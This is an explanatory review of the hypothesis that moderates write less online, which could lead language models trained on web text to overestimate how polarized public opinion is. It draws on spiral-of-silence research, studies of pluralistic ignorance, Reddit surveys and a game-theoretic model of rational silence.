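# Silent moderates and AI training data: do language models misjudge public opinion?

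## What does the hypothesis claim, and what terms does it rest on?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it acquires most of its abilities from text that people have written. Much of that text comes from the web, where people choose whether to write. Social scientists have long warned that people who speak up about politics are a poor sample of everyone with political opinions, and that observers who hear only from them can misjudge the rest. The silent-moderates hypothesis extends this warning to language models. It claims that people with middle positions write less than people with strong ones, so a model that learns from what people write overestimates how divided the public is.

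Abortion in the United States is one example. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans said abortion should be legal in some circumstances, 35% said it should be legal in any circumstances, and 13% said it should always be illegal. On Twitter that year, liberals and conservatives framed the issue in sharply different ways and matched each other's hostility, according to *Analyzing How Americans Debate Abortion*, from USC Information Sciences Institute. The study covered more than 3.5 million tweets from the months around the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision, which ended the federal right to abortion. Its finding concerns framing and tone rather than the number of people with middle positions, so it illustrates the gap between polls and Twitter but doesn't measure it.

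Other researchers have measured gaps of this kind directly. Pew Research Center's *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (2013) compared tweets with national polls for a year and found that the two often differed a great deal. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) reports that on r/politics, a large Reddit forum where members post links to political news, 74.4% of the links led to liberal-leaning outlets, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. An outlet's leaning is only a rough guide to the opinion of the person who links to it, and this comparison measures a liberal tilt, not whether moderates are underrepresented.

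Social media posts and survey answers can also differ for reasons other than silence. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared the survey answers of 1,129 people who had shared their Twitter handles with the stances that readers inferred from their tweets. The two sometimes differed, for reasons that included changes over time, survey questions and tweets that were about slightly different things, and errors by respondents and readers.

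The hypothesis rests on three older ideas about human groups. In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the *spiral of silence*, in which people who think their view is losing ground fear isolation and fall silent, making the view look even weaker and silencing more of its holders. *Self-silencing* is the individual act of withholding an opinion because of how others might react. The theory is usually applied to minorities, but moderates may well be a majority. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) describes a mathematical model in which a majority also goes quiet if the minority is cohesive enough that anyone who voices the majority view is challenged more than supported.

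*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group are wrong about what most members privately think. A spiral of silence is one process that can produce it. Another is private attitudes changing faster than public habits.

*Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly stating a preference one does not hold because of social pressure. It is worse than silence for anyone counting opinions in text, because it adds a false opinion to the record instead of just leaving out a true one. People can do either without being cowardly. Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, treats self-censorship as what rational people settle into in certain social settings.

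*False polarization* is the impression that a population is more divided than its members' private opinions are. *Participation inequality* means that a small share of users writes most of the content on a platform. It can distort the record without any self-silencing, because many people who never post are uninterested in posting rather than afraid to.

### How a model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, of which *pretraining* uses by far the most text. They assemble a *pretraining corpus* of web pages, forum threads, news, books and code, and train the model to predict the next word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

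The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. This penalty favours accurate proportions. Suppose that a certain phrase continues in one way in a share q of cases and in another way in the rest, and that the model gives the first continuation probability p. The average penalty is then

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

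which is smallest when p equals q. The pressure of pretraining is therefore towards the frequencies in the corpus, whatever relation those frequencies bear to what people think.

Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues text but does not dependably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions. In *instruction tuning*, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers. They then collect *preference labels* by having people, usually paid, compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these labels to fit a *reward model*, a separate model that gives higher scores to the sort of answer labellers preferred. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers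 are therefore a second group whose views might influence the language model, and the mathematics of this stage determines how their disagreements affect it.

A finished model can then be asked what abortion law should be, or what percentage of Americans would choose each of Gallup's answers on abortion. The position it takes on the first question is its *expressed opinion*, and its answer to the second is its *opinion estimate*. Bias in one does not imply bias in the other. RLHF may teach a model to decline to take sides without changing its estimate, and a model that leans left on every issue may still estimate the number of conservatives accurately. Political bias in a model's expressed opinions is therefore weak evidence about the hypothesis, which concerns the estimate.

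Researchers obtain the estimate in two main ways. In *direct estimation*, they ask the model for the percentages. In *persona sampling*, they describe many different people to the model, such as a 60-year-old Methodist from Ohio, have it answer the survey as each one, and count the answers.

### The four links and what they predict

The hypothesis is a chain of four claims:

1. On contested questions, moderates speak less in public than people in the opposed camps.
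2. The text and labels used in training therefore contain too few moderate views.
3. The model learns the proportions in its training material, not those in the population.
4. Its opinion estimate is wrong as a result.

Sarkar and Hadfield come close to stating the whole hypothesis in *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (March 2026). They warn that because developers train models on large-scale internet data, any divergence between online opinion and public opinion could reappear in a model's behaviour. They present this as an implication of their theory, which addresses the claim that moderates speak less. In their game-theoretic model, each user decides whether to speak and how heated to be. Speaking is more rewarding when a user's own side is heated and less rewarding when the other side is. In equilibrium, people with extreme opinions speak with intensity and moderates tend to stay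 silent, so the visible debate grows more polarized even though nobody's opinion changes. This mechanism differs from Noelle-Neumann's because the heat of the exchange silences people more than a belief that they are outnumbered does.

The hypothesis can fail at several steps. Labellers are paid to give a judgement, so the social pressure that silences a forum member may not apply to them. More importantly, the corpus contains reports of opinion polls as well as opinions. A model trained on a thousand angry posts about abortion and a dozen articles on Gallup's results could estimate public opinion from either, and the hypothesis holds only if the posts influence the estimate more than the articles do.

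If the chain holds, models should give too little weight to middle answers and show too wide a spread of opinion. Their average should shift only if one camp speaks up more than the other. In an invented example, a quarter of the population belongs to each of two opposing camps and half is in the middle, with the positions scored −1, 0 and +1.

| | Population | Text, if moderates write half as much per head | Text, if camp A also writes twice as much as camp B |
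|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A (−1) | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Middle (0) | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Camp B (+1) | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| Average | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

When only the moderates hold back, the average stays the same and only the shape of the distribution is wrong. A test that checks only whether a model's average leans left or right would miss this error.

The prediction about the average needs a qualification when the camps differ in size. In Gallup's abortion figures, the "any circumstances" camp is almost three times as large as the "always illegal" camp. If people who answered "some" each wrote half as much as everyone else, the shares in the text would be about 48% for "any circumstances", 34% for "some" and 18% for "always illegal". The average on the same three-point scale would move from 0.22 to 0.30, towards the "any circumstances" camp, because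 that camp has more members, even though members of both camps wrote the same amount each.

### Who counts as a moderate

So far "moderate" has meant someone whose position on a given question lies between the opposed camps. Pollsters and political commentators often use the word more loosely. It may also describe people whose strong views cancel out on a left-right scale, or people who pay little attention to politics and answer more or less at random. All three kinds of people can get the same middling score, and political scientists disagree about how many of each there are.

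Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that such scores measure consistency, not moderation. A voter with one far-left and one far-right position scores at the centre of the scale, while a politician with two mildly conservative positions scores at its edge. To measure positions directly, he offered respondents seven concrete policies on each of twelve issues, numbered from left to right. Policy 3 was the typical Democratic position, policy 5 the typical Republican one, and policy 4 fell in between and was often the status quo. Policies 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than most politicians in either party support. On the typical issue, 18% of the public chose the middle policy and about 45% chose one of the four extreme ones. People with centrist scores were no more likely than others to favour moderate policies.

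Broockman asked 515 of the respondents the same questions again in a later wave. Answers on a given issue correlated at 0.56 between the waves, while answers on different issues correlated at only 0.13. This suggests that the answers were not just noise, and that many people have fairly stable views on particular issues, even though their view on one issue does little to predict their view on another.

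*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the political centre. The study tested which of three statistical patterns best predicted each person's answers among 285,485 survey respondents, most of whom had answered at least 20 yes-or-no policy questions. In the left-right pattern, the chance of a conservative answer depends on the person's left-right position relative to the question's cut-off point. In the idiosyncratic pattern, each question has its own fixed rate of support, and knowing one of a person's answers does not help to predict another. In the inattentive pattern, every answer is equally likely to be yes or no. For example, a real centrist would oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to 15 dollars an hour, whereas an inattentive respondent is about as likely to endorse both as to oppose both.

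The left-right pattern fitted 72.8% of respondents, the idiosyncratic pattern 20.7% and the inattentive pattern 6.5%. The 72.8% includes committed liberals and conservatives as well as moderates. The left-right pattern still fitted more than half of respondents at most points near the middle of the scale, and Fowler and colleagues consider those respondents genuine centrists.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the method favours this result. The left-right pattern can fit people anywhere along a line, but the idiosyncratic pattern fits only one profile of views. If libertarians fit that profile, people with exactly the opposite views would not, and the method would tend to classify them as left-right centrists. When Broockman and Lauderdale simulated respondents whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another, the method classed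 three-quarters of them as left-right thinkers. They also point out that a yes-or-no question divides the public at a single point, so it can never show that anyone holds a middle position.

The objection seriously weakens the inference from a middling score to middling views, but it does not prove that centrists are rare. For a claim about answers to single questions, Broockman's scales are the better evidence because his respondents could pick a middle policy, though he grants that the scales have room for improvement. The size of the middle also depends on how broad the middle option is. Gallup's "some circumstances" covers views ranging from allowing abortion only to save the woman's life to forbidding it only late in pregnancy, and half the country falls in that range. Broockman's middle option is one specific policy. A model that reflected no moderate views could understate the middle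 by 50 points on Gallup's question but by only 18 on Broockman's typical issue.

The effect also depends on who stays silent. If people with mixed but strong views do, the text loses strong opinions and unusual combinations of them, but not necessarily middle answers to individual questions. Inattentive people may have no opinion to withhold, so a survey that records their guesses will differ from the web even where nobody feels pressure to stay silent. One of Broockman's results could even reverse the prediction that models will show too wide a spread of opinion. The people who knew most about politics sided most consistently with one party, but they were less likely than others to support policies more extreme than either party's. If they also write most of the political text online, a model could underestimate how many Americans hold such extreme views.

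## How well established are self-silencing and the misjudging of majorities?

The silent-moderates hypothesis begins with people who keep their opinions to themselves, a behaviour communication researchers have studied for half a century. Psychologists and economists have separately documented groups in which most members misjudge what the others think. There is good evidence for both findings, but much weaker evidence that the silence causes the misjudgements.

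### Noelle-Neumann's theory

Noelle-Neumann's *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) starts from the premise that most people fear isolation, and that avoiding it matters more to them than trusting their own judgement. She drew on experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Her theory concerns people like the four-fifths or so of Asch's subjects who wavered at least once.

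People who fear isolation watch for signs of it. Noelle-Neumann said they have a "quasi-statistical organ", a sense of which opinions are common and which are gaining or losing ground. This sense draws on conversation and on the mass media, which people depend on for almost everything outside their own surroundings. Those who think their side is winning talk freely, while those who think it is losing grow unsure of themselves and say less. The side that talks more then looks stronger, so more of its opponents fall silent, and the process repeats.

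In this theory, how people expect opinion to change matters more than how they think it is divided now. In January 1971, West Germans were about evenly divided over whether to recognise East Germany. Among supporters of recognition, 49% thought most people agreed with them, compared with 57% of opponents. But 70% of supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, while only 29% of opponents expected the same of theirs. On Noelle-Neumann's account, supporters therefore had less reason to stay silent.

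She measured willingness to speak with what became known as the train test. Interviewers asked people whether they would join in if other passengers on a long train journey began to discuss a controversial subject. Across four topics and nearly 10,000 interviews, 36% said they would and 51% said they would not. In August 1972 she compared two groups who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of the 229 who welcomed this, 53% were willing to discuss it on the train, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. That is about 121 willing speakers in favour and 109 against, so a passenger who counted voices would have thought the two sides nearly even, with the smaller one slightly ahead.

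The difference appeared among both politically interested and uninterested people, so political interest doesn't explain it. Sex, age and income might explain part of it. Men, younger people and people with higher incomes were more willing to talk about any of the topics, and the article does not separate the effects of these traits from the effect of feeling on the losing side.

Two of Noelle-Neumann's twelve topics went against the theory. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were minorities of 17% to 25%, yet they were at least as willing to speak as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a "hard core" whose members have grown used to isolation or keep to like-minded people and media. This exception makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can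 call any talkative minority a hard core after the fact. It also matters to anyone who infers opinions from a public record, because the members of a small minority who remain vocal may be its most committed.

Later accounts of the theory, such as Griffin's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*, add that the question must be morally loaded. The 1974 article does not state this condition, though many of its topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, meet it. The reasoning is that people who disagree with others about right and wrong may look bad and lose friends, whereas disagreeing about a fact only makes them look mistaken.

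The spiral of silence theory predicts that anyone who feels outnumbered or on the losing side will tend to stay silent, wherever their views fall on the scale. That could be a socialist in a conservative village, a conservative on a left-leaning forum, or a moderate caught between two hostile camps. In a group that believes most people hold the middle view, the theory predicts that members with strong views will hold back, making the group's conversation look more moderate than its members are. Evidence for the theory therefore supports the silent-moderates hypothesis only where moderates feel outnumbered.

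### How large the effect is

Researchers have run the train test and later versions of it many times, and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, estimate the typical size of the effect. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997), in *Perceived Support for One's Opinions and Willingness to Speak Out*, combined 17 surveys with more than 9,500 respondents. The correlation between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak was about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. They conclude that the relationship is stronger and more robust than researchers had thought. It is stronger than the 1997 estimate, but a correlation of 0.10 still accounts for only 1% of the variation in who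 speaks.

Even an effect of that size can change how a debate looks. Suppose that half of a group feels supported, half feels outnumbered, and half of all members speak. A correlation of 0.10 then means that 55% of the supported speak and 45% of the outnumbered do. The table applies such rates to an invented question on which 40% of people hold the minority view and know that they are a minority. It assumes that those of them who write at all write as much as anyone else. The last row uses a survey of Reddit users, described below.

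| Evidence | Majority members who speak | Minority members who speak | Apparent size of a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 meta-analysis (0.05) | 53% | 47% | 37% |
| 2018 meta-analysis, average (0.10) | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| 2018 meta-analysis, largest effect (0.34) | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| Reddit survey | 47% or 53% | 28% | 28% or 26% |

The largest correlation in the 2018 analysis, 0.34, was for people talking with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, those that people meet in their own lives rather than only in the news. Most of these conversations are never written down. The correlation did not vary with the number of listeners, their opinions, the type of sample or the design of the study.

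The meta-analysis found that the perceived climate of opinion had no weaker an effect online, which is the result that matters most for web text. Single studies vary more. *Influences on Opinion Expression*, a survey experiment, found that fear of isolation reduced people's willingness to speak, but by a smaller amount when they imagined an online chat room than when they imagined a face-to-face discussion. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because fear of isolation is a personal trait, not a perception of what others think. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked Americans about Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance. People were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation on the subject at work if they felt that their co-workers agreed with them, and about twice as likely to say they would join one on Facebook if they felt that their network there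 agreed.

Readers also seem to respond more to the opinions of other commenters than to those of the general population. *Polls Versus Commenters* (Nekmat, 2019) reports an online experiment that varied both. Agreement with the commenters on a forum affected whether participants expressed their opinions, while agreement with opinion polls had no such overall effect. If that holds generally, publishing a poll will do little to get silent people to speak up in a hostile thread.

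Most of these studies collect data at a single point in time, but a spiral of silence develops over time. Matthes notes in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few researchers have tested this dynamic part of the theory. He surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and examined whether changes in the climate of opinion they perceived were related to changes in how readily they spoke. The results supported the theory. A weak effect could in principle build up through such feedback, but one panel on one topic does not show how often this happens or how far it goes before only a hard core still speaks out.

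### Saying and doing

Nearly all of this evidence relies on what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. People who tell an interviewer that they would join a conversation on a train may keep quiet when they are on one, and people who say they would never comment on a post may do so when one makes them angry. Because the error could go in either direction, the published correlations may not be upper limits.

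Some researchers think the estimates are too low. Neuwirth, Frederick and Mayo (2007), in *The Spiral of Silence and Fear of Isolation*, studied opinions about a possible invasion of Iraq shortly before the 2002 Congressional elections. They separated fear of isolation from general nervousness about speaking, found that the two predict different things, and concluded that the usual measures of opinion expression had probably underestimated conformity. A second reply is that *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* found the correlation did not depend on how researchers measured expression. This helps only to the extent that the pooled studies include observed speech, and most research in the field has used hypothetical questions.

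Surveys that ask people directly whether they feel free to speak have a similar problem. According to the Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*, about three to four times as many Americans said they did not feel free to express themselves as in the McCarthy era of the 1950s. This is a large change in how people feel, but it does not show how many opinions went unspoken or which ones.

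### Self-silencing on Reddit

The most relevant test for web text comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose comparison of links and members on r/politics appeared in the previous section. They wanted to measure self-silencing on topics that a forum's members consider acceptable to discuss. A list drawn from existing posts would omit the topics people avoid, so they used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to generate one. They gave it the name, description and rules of r/politics and of r/worldnews, a forum for international news, and it proposed 20 controversial topics for each forum, with two opposing viewpoints per topic.

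The researchers then discarded seven topics that were confusing or one-sided, and removed three more after 46 active members of the two forums reviewed the rest. They drew 11 of the remaining 30 topics at random, including abortion rights, military spending and affirmative action. Finally, 63 other members saw each of these topics beside four taken from real discussions and picked the one least likely to appear on their forum. They picked GPT-4's topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

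For the survey, the researchers recruited active members of political forums through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant chose up to five relevant topics per forum, picked the viewpoint they agreed with, and estimated how far most members of the forum agreed with it. They then imagined a post on the topic where nobody had yet voiced their view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to voice it from their main account. The final sample has 439 responses from 58 people across twelve forums, including 21 Democrats and 21 Republicans.

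When participants thought most members did not share their view, they said they would probably post it in 27.9% of responses. The researchers count the other 72.1% as silence, but these were ratings of 4 or lower, which measure stated reluctance and include people who were undecided. Many people also don't post even when they expect agreement. For responses where participants felt in the majority, the paper gives the share who would probably post as 47.2% in one passage and 52.8% in another. The two figures add up to 100%, so one is probably the share who would not post. Either way, roughly half of the people who expected agreement were also reluctant to post. Feeling outnumbered lowered the rating by about three-quarters of a point after adjustment for how often participants usually post, how strongly they held the view and several other traits.

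Results varied by topic and forum. On affirmative action, participants were four times as likely to share a view they thought popular than one they thought unpopular, but on drone warfare they were slightly more willing to share an unpopular one. Participants were more willing to dissent on forums they saw as diverse, and less willing on forums where moderators removed many posts. These are correlations, and moderators may remove more posts on forums that are already hostile.

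How much participants held back also depended on whether they were posting or voting. They would probably upvote 65.4% of the views they held but thought unpopular, compared with 83.0% of those they held and thought popular. This gap was much smaller than the one for posting. They would upvote just over half of the unpopular views they were unwilling to post. Upvotes on Reddit are anonymous, so they may reflect some of the opinion missing from the comments.

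The design provides almost no evidence on whether moderates stay silent. Each topic offered only two opposed viewpoints, and the researchers dropped 122 responses in which participants could not say which one they held. Some of those participants may have been moderates. Participants also counted as outnumbered if they said most members were neutral, so some of the silenced views may be strong opinions held by people who thought their forum was moderate. The survey covered only active members, so it missed people who left a forum, or never joined it, because they felt unwelcome. It also cannot show what members posted or what the wider public thinks.

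On r/politics, the share of links that lean liberal is larger than the share of members who are liberal, but the two figures come from separate data. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 218 active members and collected 50,000 posts from 2022 and 2023, of which 59% linked to an outlet whose political leaning a rating site had assessed. Self-silencing by conservatives and moderates could explain the gap, but so could a few dozen liberals posting most of the links, or members of all views linking to large news outlets that the site rates as left of centre.

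### Majorities that misjudge themselves

Noelle-Neumann linked silence to misjudgement in one of her hypotheses. She proposed that when people misjudge public opinion, they overestimate the view whose holders display it more in public. She wrote that confirming this would take further studies. Researchers have since found many cases where members of a majority misjudge how common their own view is, but the studies seldom measure who had been speaking.

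Prentice and Miller (1993) provided a classic example in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. They asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking habits at the university, and how comfortable the average student was. On an 11-point scale, students put their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7.0. If they had reported their own comfort accurately and judged other students correctly, the two averages would have matched. Students misjudged one another because they saw others drink but could not see their doubts. Some may also have understated their own comfort to the researchers, which would exaggerate the gap. In a follow-up over one semester, men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while women's did not.

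In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) also tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only about 63% of the others in the room agreed. The researchers then told a random half the true figure and offered all the men a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. In the informed group 32% chose the service, compared with 23% in the other group. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The men had evidently held back partly because of what they thought their neighbours believed.

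The best-known case of people misjudging a large national majority is American climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public support for several policies. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*. About 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average estimate was 37%. Between 80% and 90% of people underestimated support for such policies. Republicans and regular viewers of the right-leaning channel Fox News were furthest off, by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on the policy. Still, the average error exceeded 20 points in every group by age, race, gender, education and party. Supporters of a carbon tax thus had good reason to think they were outnumbered, and Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts that people who think this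 will stay silent.

Some arithmetic suggests that silence alone could not have produced the error. If people estimated support by counting the voices they heard, they would have to hear each opponent about three and a half times as often as each supporter for 67% support to seem like 37%. Zhao and colleagues found a ratio of about two to one between popular and unpopular views, which would make 67% seem like 50%. The average effect in the 2018 meta-analysis would make it seem like 62%.

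### Explanations other than silence

People might misjudge a majority because the people they know are unrepresentative. Landgren and colleagues tested whether *homophily*, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, could explain the climate results. In their simulations, each person estimates public support by averaging their own opinion with those of their contacts. Everyone can see their contacts' opinions, so the model does not include self-silencing.

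Homophily easily explains why opponents of a policy underestimate its support, but it does not explain well why supporters do too. If two-thirds of a population support a policy, and any two people who agree are twice as likely to know each other as two who disagree, opponents will see 50% support around them and supporters will see 80%. The average estimate will be 70%, which is slightly too high. Supporters would underestimate their own numbers only if they associated with opponents more than they would by chance. In the simulations, only about 6% of the combinations of settings in one type of network, and 3% in the other, gave average errors as large as the real ones.

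The simulations came much closer to the survey when the researchers moved some opponents into the best-connected positions, to imitate media that give opponents disproportionate attention. Moving fewer than 10% of the people was enough to make both sides underestimate support, and opponents underestimated it more, as in the survey. Real coverage may not have this bias, however. An earlier study of American television by Landgren and other researchers found that some channels covered climate policy very favourably and others very critically, without a clear tilt towards critics overall. Landgren and colleagues do not settle why people underestimate support, and they list self-silencing by supporters among the explanations still to be explored.

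Another possible explanation, unrelated to politics or social networks, is that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) cites a poll in which Americans estimated that over 20% of the population identified as LGBT, when the best estimate at the time was about 3%. In a similar YouGov survey, respondents estimated that 34% of American adults were left-handed, but the true figure is 10% to 12%. Social pressure doesn't make people hide or exaggerate which hand they use, so errors of this kind can arise without it.

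*The psychophysics of society* explains the pattern as sensible reasoning under uncertainty, in which people combine what they have perceived with a prior expectation of how large groups tend to be. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, apply the account to ethnic and religious minorities. In the version that Landgren and colleagues use, the combination is a weighted average of log-odds, where the odds of a share f are f/(1 − f):

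log-odds of the estimate = γ × log-odds of the observed share + (1 − γ) × log-odds of the prior.

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when people are less certain of what they have seen. With γ at 0.5 and a prior of 50%, someone who observes 67% support will report 59%.

This account fits the Saudi result quite well. With a prior of 50% and a γ of about 0.28, an observed share of 87% becomes an estimate of 63%, so the men's guesses could reflect uncertainty even if none of them had ever hidden his opinion. The later change in behaviour shows that the guesses mattered, but it doesn't show what caused them.

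The same account cannot explain the carbon tax estimates on its own. A pull towards 50% can bring 67% closer to 50% but not below it. To arrive at 37% after observing 67%, people must start from a prior of 37% or lower, whatever the value of γ. If γ is 0.5, the prior must be about 15%. Americans would need some reason to expect climate policies to be unpopular. Landgren and colleagues also point out that inferring such a prior from the wrong estimates and then using it to explain them would be circular.

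Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, make a similar objection based on experiments on perception. They showed people sets of faces in which 45% were Black, and the average estimate was above 50%, which a pull towards a prior of 50% or less cannot produce. Participants also overestimated Black faces more than White faces when each made up 25% of the set. Kardosh and Sklar argue that members of minorities stand out, so people notice and remember more of them, but they accept that uncertainty also plays a part. Opponents of a popular policy might stand out in the same way, though the experiments tested perception of faces, not opinions.

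People can also mistake the amount of content for the number of people behind it. Lee and colleagues reported three studies of this with 1,090 Americans in *PNAS Nexus* in December 2025. On average, participants believed that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news. According to data from the platforms, very active groups of 3% to 7% of users produce most of this material. Most people who never post it have no such comment to withhold, so they are not censoring themselves. Telling participants how few users were responsible corrected the misperception and made them less gloomy about the country.

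## Are moderates the ones who stay silent online?

The evidence on self-silencing so far concerns people who feel outnumbered, and moderates may not feel that way. Sarkar and Hadfield suggest that moderates might keep quiet because speaking up has some downside for everyone, and people with lukewarm views gain less from it. Their paper is theoretical, so it works out what would follow if people had such motives. Surveys of who posts mostly find that people near the centre write less about politics, but the findings are mixed on whether fear is the reason.

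### A model of rational silence

In the model, each person has a fixed opinion between 0 and 1 on a proposal. People below 0.5 disapprove of it and the rest approve. *Opinion strength*, v, equals the opinion for approvers and one minus the opinion for disapprovers, so it runs from 0.5 for a perfect moderate to 1 for someone with no reservations. In each round, two people meet at random, and each chooses how intensely to speak, from 0 (silence) to 1 (threats of violence and other extreme behaviour).

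A person who speaks with intensity g to a partner who speaks with intensity h receives a payoff of

n · v · λ · g^(1−h) + (1 − n) · v · μ^h · g − α · g.

Here n is the share of the population that the person believes is on their side. λ, which is above 1, represents the boost from talking to an ally, and μ, which is below 1, represents the damping effect of a heated opponent. α represents the time, stress and any platform penalties that come with speaking.

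If the partner is silent, h is 0 and the payoff shrinks to

g · [v(1 + n(λ − 1)) − α].

Speaking pays if the bracket is positive and hurts if it is negative. A person therefore does best to stay silent when

v < α / (1 + n(λ − 1)).

Suppose, for convenience, that α is 0.9, n is 0.5 and λ is 2. The threshold is then 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, and everyone with an opinion between 0.4 and 0.6 says nothing. Sarkar and Hadfield set α at 0.7 in their own illustration, which lowers the threshold to about 0.47. No one's v can be below 0.5, so even a perfect moderate would speak to a silent partner. But they say the perfect moderate stays silent in that situation, which doesn't fit the formula.

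Moderates can still fall silent at the lower cost if they expect a heated exchange. In the simulations, people use their beliefs about other people's opinions to estimate how intense the discussion will be, then choose their own best intensity and stay silent if it is below 0.3. With α at 0.7, λ at 2 and μ at 0.5, people who think the average opinion strength is 0.6 expect an intensity of about 0.44, and only those with opinions between 0.47 and 0.53 stay silent. If they think the average is 0.85, they expect an intensity of about 0.63, and those with opinions between 0.37 and 0.63 stay silent. A false belief that others are extreme is therefore enough to silence more moderates, and their silence makes the belief look true.

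The paper's commentary also wrongly describes the threshold as rising when people come to believe that more of the population agrees with them. In the formula it falls, because n is in the denominator and λ is greater than 1. With α at 0.9 and λ at 2, a person who expects 20% of others to be allies speaks only if v is above 0.75, while a person who expects 80% has a threshold of 0.5 and speaks however moderate they are. The proof supports the formula, which, unlike the commentary, is also consistent with Noelle-Neumann's view that people who feel supported talk more.

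The theorem is narrower than the idea of silent moderates. It assumes two camps of equal size and is about the average strength of opinion in the population. If that average is below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which nobody speaks. The result about individual moderates comes from applying the payoff formula to each person separately.

Much of that result is also built into the payoff, which multiplies the reward for speaking by v. This amounts to assuming that people near 0.5 care less about being heard. The assumption fits someone who slightly prefers a proposal to the status quo much better than it fits a committed defender of a compromise. Someone who feels strongly that abortion should be legal until the fifteenth week and illegal afterwards has a middle position and an intense opinion, and the model cannot represent both.

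### Organizations and recommender systems

Sarkar and Hadfield attribute false beliefs about other people to what they call viewpoint organizations, such as news media, advocacy groups and political influencers. These organizations give people an impression of what each side thinks by choosing whom to interview, whose posts to share and what words to use. They can exaggerate, but audiences ignore signals that are too far from what they already believe.

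The paper compares two types of organization. A participatory organization wants as many people as possible to speak, so it makes both sides look milder than they are. An ideological organization wants to move the average *expressed* opinion towards its preferred extreme. It can do this without persuading anyone, by scaring the moderates on its own side into silence. If the opposing side's true average is 0.4, the organization's best signal is about 0.2, and if its own side's average is 0.7, its best signal is close to 0.9. In simulations with 100 people, participation was highest under a participatory organization, lower with no organization and much lower under an ideological one.

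The last part of the model is a recommender system that chooses what each user sees. It tries signals from both types of organization, learns which ones get each user to speak, and shows that user more of them. The simulated users sort themselves into communities. Among approvers, whose true average is 0.6, members of participatory communities averaged 0.67 and members of ideological communities 0.70, while those who joined neither averaged 0.52. These silent approvers also had the most distorted beliefs. They put the other side's average at 0.16, when it was 0.4, and their own side's at 0.91, when it was 0.6. The main divide was therefore between users who spoke and users who didn't, and even the participatory communities gave a somewhat exaggerated picture of opinion.

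In one simulation, penalizing heated language more heavily for everyone, as a uniform moderation policy would, made the distortion worse. It reduced participation by moderates more than by people with extreme views, because moderates had less to gain from speaking. Sarkar and Hadfield suggest treating heated moderates more leniently than heated extremists, but concede that political communities may find it unacceptable to regulate speech by its content.

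These results all come from theorems and simulations. Nobody has fitted α, λ or μ to real users, so we can't use the model to estimate how many moderates are silent on any platform.

### Who posts about politics

In September 2020, Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* found that only 9% of American social media users often posted about political or social issues, while 30% rarely did and 40% never did. Little seems to have changed since. Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*, a June 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, found that 8% said they often discussed politics there and 33% said they occasionally did.

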